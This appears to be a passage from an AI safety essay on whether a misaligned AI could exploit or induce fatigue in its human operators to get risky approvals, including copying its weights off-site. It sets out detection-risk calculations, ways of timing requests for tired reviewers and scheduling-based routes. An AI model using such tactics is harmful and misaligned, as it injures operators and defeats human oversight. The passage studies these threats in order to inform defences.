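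This is weak evidence about an AI. Manson lived with his followers and could give them drugs himself, so he had much of the control over people's surroundings that an AI lacks. Influence can also go well beyond argument without involving the body. The commenter's other example is Daryl Davis, a Black musician who got members of the Ku Klux Klan to leave it without drugging anyone.

### Reasons to doubt it

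Sleep loss builds up slowly, and an AI can't choose which of an operator's decisions the sleep loss affects. It can influence only her decision about the servers by giving her an argument about them.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* notes that an AI could wait for an opportunity, as Lenin did through years of failure until a war gave him one. But AI companies replace their models often, so a system might be gone before a slow effect became useful. Levy and colleagues asked eight researchers how realistic several persuasion scenarios were. Those who gave low ratings tended to mention barriers such as the need to avoid monitors and coordinate many copies of a model over a long time. Wearing someone down physically would take at least as much coordination as a long campaign of persuasion.

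A worn-out operator is also less useful to the AI. It would rely on her permissions and her colleagues' trust, and she could lose both if her work suffers. Her manager might move her to another project or bring in someone who has never worked with the system.

If people discovered what the AI was doing, it could lose far more than one approval. *Position* (2025), a paper on attacks against people who rely on AI advice, describes how these attacks limit themselves. The more often an attack makes the AI perform badly, the faster users lose confidence in it, and the attack can't influence users who have stopped relying on the AI. Evidence that an AI had harmed someone's health would presumably destroy confidence faster than ordinary errors do, and among all its operators at once.

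Intelligence doesn't remove the limits of a text channel. A chess program that beats every grandmaster could still lose to a casual player if it started with half its pieces. Similarly, an AI that can only send text lacks most of the ways to affect a person's body. It can't pour someone a drink or stop her from closing her laptop. These limits also affect persuasion, but text is well suited to giving reasons.

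An AI can influence an operator's decisions through her body only if its text changes what she does in the evening and her tiredness then changes what she decides the next day. An AI that could reliably get her to stay up until 2 a.m. might be able to get the approval it wants by asking for it. This argument isn't conclusive, because people are more careful about what they approve than about when they go to bed.

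Finally, AI can already persuade people through argument, and does so better than elite debaters in text conversations. In the five scenarios that Levy and colleagues develop, the AI relies on information and trust. In one, an AI gives a company's chief executive slanted briefings for a year, then exaggerates a competitor's progress, and the company cuts its safety testing short. This doesn't require anyone to be tired. However, the scenarios can't show that tiredness would be useless, because Levy and colleagues deliberately left out influence that doesn't work through communication.

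### Persuasion or deference?

A second forum post, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, makes the most detailed case that an AI could rely on trust. It describes an AI that falsely tells a busy politician that a longtime adviser is working against them. The AI gained influence after the politician ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill and the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Many of its other surprising claims have also turned out to be true, and the lie seems to have independent support because the politician's staff use the same AI.

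The author lists what shapes people's beliefs, including a source's track record, the opinions of colleagues and authorities, repetition and self-interest. An AI could use all of these on a well-rested person. The author thinks the hardest thing for it to overcome is a person's own effort to check whether a claim is true. Tiredness seems likely to reduce that effort, so lost sleep could help an AI persuade people even if it achieved little alone.

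A commenter replied that persuasion was the wrong name for the danger. They argued that human technical advisers often exaggerate the threats in their own field or have political biases, yet their influence on politicians hasn't destroyed democracy. The commenter expected AI advisers to be a similar problem unless decision makers could no longer understand the issues and had to defer on nearly everything, in which case the cause would be the AI's competence. The author answered that an AI would have more reach than a human adviser because it would also act as an assistant that decides what information the politician sees. The commenter, who had been imagining somewhat less capable AIs, agreed that the temptation to defer to more capable ones would be strong, but still thought "persuasion" was the wrong word for it.

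If the commenter is right, a misaligned AI would get most of its influence by being good at its job, and harming operators would put that influence at risk. An operator who approves nearly everything because the AI is nearly always right would do so even when well rested. Tiredness matters more while she still understands the work well enough to refuse, since it could make her defer sooner. Degrading operators' physiology would therefore help an AI most during a middle period, when it is capable enough to plan but people can still check what it does.

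### A worked choice

A simple calculation shows how small the advantage might be. All the numbers are illustrative. Suppose an AI's argument for wider access succeeds 10% of the time. In the advice experiment described earlier, a night without sleep raised the weight of advice from 0.34 to 0.43. Nobody knows whether approvals would rise in the same proportion, but if they did,

10% × 43/34 ≈ 12.6%

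Tiredness would add about 2.6 percentage points. If being caught costs the AI as much as success gains it, causing the tiredness pays only if it raises the chance of being caught by less than 2.6 points. More generally, if *p* is the chance that argument succeeds alone and *m* is the number by which tiredness multiplies it,

largest extra risk worth taking = p × (m − 1) × (gain from success / cost of being caught)

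The table keeps *p* at 10% and varies the multiplier and the stakes. The last three columns give the largest rise in the chance of being caught, in percentage points, that would still be worth it to the AI.

| Basis for the multiplier | Multiplier | Success with tiredness | Being caught costs half what success gains | Costs the same | Costs ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice from the highly ranked adviser | 1.13 | 11.3% | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
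| Advice from both advisers | 1.26 | 12.6% | 5.3 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| Advice from the middling adviser | 1.55 | 15.5% | 10.9 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Signing a false statement at the first request | 2.75 | 27.5% | 35 | 17.5 | 1.8 |

The route looks much better for the AI in the bottom row, but the top row probably better describes an AI that its operators already trust.

The stakes matter as much as the multiplier. For an ordinary approval, such as access to more servers, the AI would probably lose far more by being caught than it would gain by succeeding, because the company could retrain it or shut it down. The last column then applies, and almost any added risk is too much. But an approval that would put the AI beyond the company's reach, such as permission to copy its weights to an outside server, might be worth more to the AI than everything it could lose. The danger that an AI would choose this route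 is therefore concentrated in a few decisions.

Because the effect is slow, even a small daily risk of being caught adds up. If the AI has a 0.1% chance of being caught on each of 30 days, its total risk is about 3%, which exceeds the 2.6-point limit in the central case. Making more requests of the tired operator wouldn't necessarily raise that limit. If ten small approvals are together worth as much as one large one, the limit stays the same.

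Wearing her down too much could also hurt the AI's chances, because she might go on sick leave or lose her access before the request arrives. If nobody else can approve the request and the chance of either is more than about 21%, the AI's overall success rate falls back below 10%, even if nobody suspects the AI. A bad month might also make her angry instead of compliant. With the figures from the first of the disputed anger experiments, anger would cut the AI's success rate to 6.3%, and a one-in-four chance of causing it would shrink the gain from 2.6 percentage points to about 1.1.

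Tiredness can add more to the chance of success when the AI's argument is more persuasive, up to a limit. The eight researchers estimated that access to a scheming AI, compared with one that wasn't scheming, would raise the chance of a harmful decision by 20 to 30 percentage points on average, though their answers ranged from under 5 to over 30. If argument succeeded 25% of the time, the central multiplier would add 6.6 points instead of 2.6. If argument succeeded 90% of the time, tiredness could add at most 10 points.

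Other methods face a similar trade-off. Levy and colleagues suggest that more aggressive persuasion is probably more likely to be caught, but has more influence if nobody notices. A poor argument can also make an overseer more suspicious. An AI therefore has to compare wearing someone down with other ways of gaining more influence, such as leaving out an inconvenient fact, which takes seconds.

### Why exploiting usually beats inducing

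The calculation so far assumes that the AI has to cause the operator's tiredness. If she is already tired, the AI gets the same 12.6% without taking the risk of tiring her.

Suppose the operators are tired half the time for ordinary reasons. Requests made at random times would then succeed 11.3% of the time. Keeping the operators tired all the time would raise that by 1.3 percentage points, half the gain the earlier calculation suggested. If the AI can wait until they are tired, inducing tiredness only saves it time.

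An AI that works with many people doesn't have to wait long for one of them to be tired. If each of ten operators has a 20% chance of being badly tired on a given day, and their tiredness is unrelated, the chance that at least one is tired is 89%. This helps the AI only if any one of them can approve the request alone. Before a product launch, all ten might be tired. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* describes the same kind of selection as a way an AI might gain political power. The AI could approach many people, start with those who are already easy to sway, and concentrate on the ones who make progress.

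The mystic Rasputin gained influence over Russia's last tsar and tsarina because their son had haemophilia and they believed Rasputin could heal the boy. He benefited from the illness but did not cause it. His influence also depended on the parents' need for a healer. Other members of the elite, who had no sick child for him to treat, murdered him in 1916.

AI security researchers mostly expect attackers to use weaknesses that already exist. Dassanayake and colleagues think an AI could take advantage of the moments when competition between AI companies is fiercest to encourage risky decisions. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) describes how attackers could exploit approval fatigue where agents produce many small changes. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) lists alert fatigue and time pressure among the predictable ways that human oversight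 fails.

The same reviewers cite the CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty software update crashed computers around the world, and the trading losses at Knight Capital and the French bank Société Générale. They say all three corporate disasters involved accepted changes or failures of oversight rather than exceptionally skilled concealment. An AI that can rely on failures like these has less reason to make an operator ill.

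Exploiting people's existing tiredness also has drawbacks for the AI. It has to work out who is tired, and its timing could leave a trace if its riskiest requests kept arriving on people's worst days. A company that found such a pattern would still struggle to interpret it, since deadlines produce both tired people and risky requests. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), which is about protecting users of humanlike AI, draws a similar distinction between outside pressure and harm that the system itself produces. The system should avoid becoming an instrument of outside pressure, and its designers should prevent the harm it produces. Investigators would find it easier to establish that a system had caused harm, because they could look for something it had done to the person, whereas an AI that only made a request on a bad day may have done nothing that looks wrong.

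### When inducing could still win

This route becomes more practical if an AI sets people's schedules. A system that assigns shifts, on-call duty or review work doesn't have to persuade anyone to stay up, so being limited to text matters much less. Causing tiredness would take little extra effort, and a harmful schedule might look like an ordinary bad one. The company would at least have a written record of who worked when, and it could avoid most of the problem by not letting a system set the hours of the people who supervise it.

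Inducing impairment could also be the better option when an AI needs people to miss errors rather than agree with it. In the earlier made-up example of reviewers, tiredness let 20 more of every 100 dangerous requests past a person deciding alone, a gain of 20 points instead of 2.6. Inducing tiredness would then be worthwhile for the AI if it raised the risk of being caught by up to 20 points, assuming being caught was as bad for the AI as success was good. If being caught was ten times as bad, the limit would be 2 points. Argument would work poorly here because defending a hidden flaw draws attention to it.

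Even so, an AI might not need tired reviewers. Levy and colleagues cite studies in which people seemed bad at spotting sabotage even with help from another AI. If rested reviewers already missed 80% of the dangerous changes, tiredness could raise that rate by at most 20 percentage points. The AI could also give people more to check.

The last exception is a system that learns the habit from reward without planning it. If training rewarded an agent each time a person approved a request, it would reinforce anything that raised approvals, including sending requests when people are in a hurry. The risk of discovery wouldn't deter such a system, because it wouldn't be weighing risks. Williams and colleagues' chatbot, which learned from simulated users' ratings to encourage drug use, may have been such a system.

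In training, an agent could quickly learn that sending requests in large batches gets more of them approved, because an approval can follow a request within minutes. Keeping people awake would be much harder to learn because the benefit would come only weeks later. The first habit to appear would therefore probably be a form of exploiting. It would turn into inducing if the batches grew so large that people stayed late to finish them. A developer could remove much of the incentive by rewarding the agent for work that rested reviewers still judged to be good several weeks later, rather than for the approval itself.
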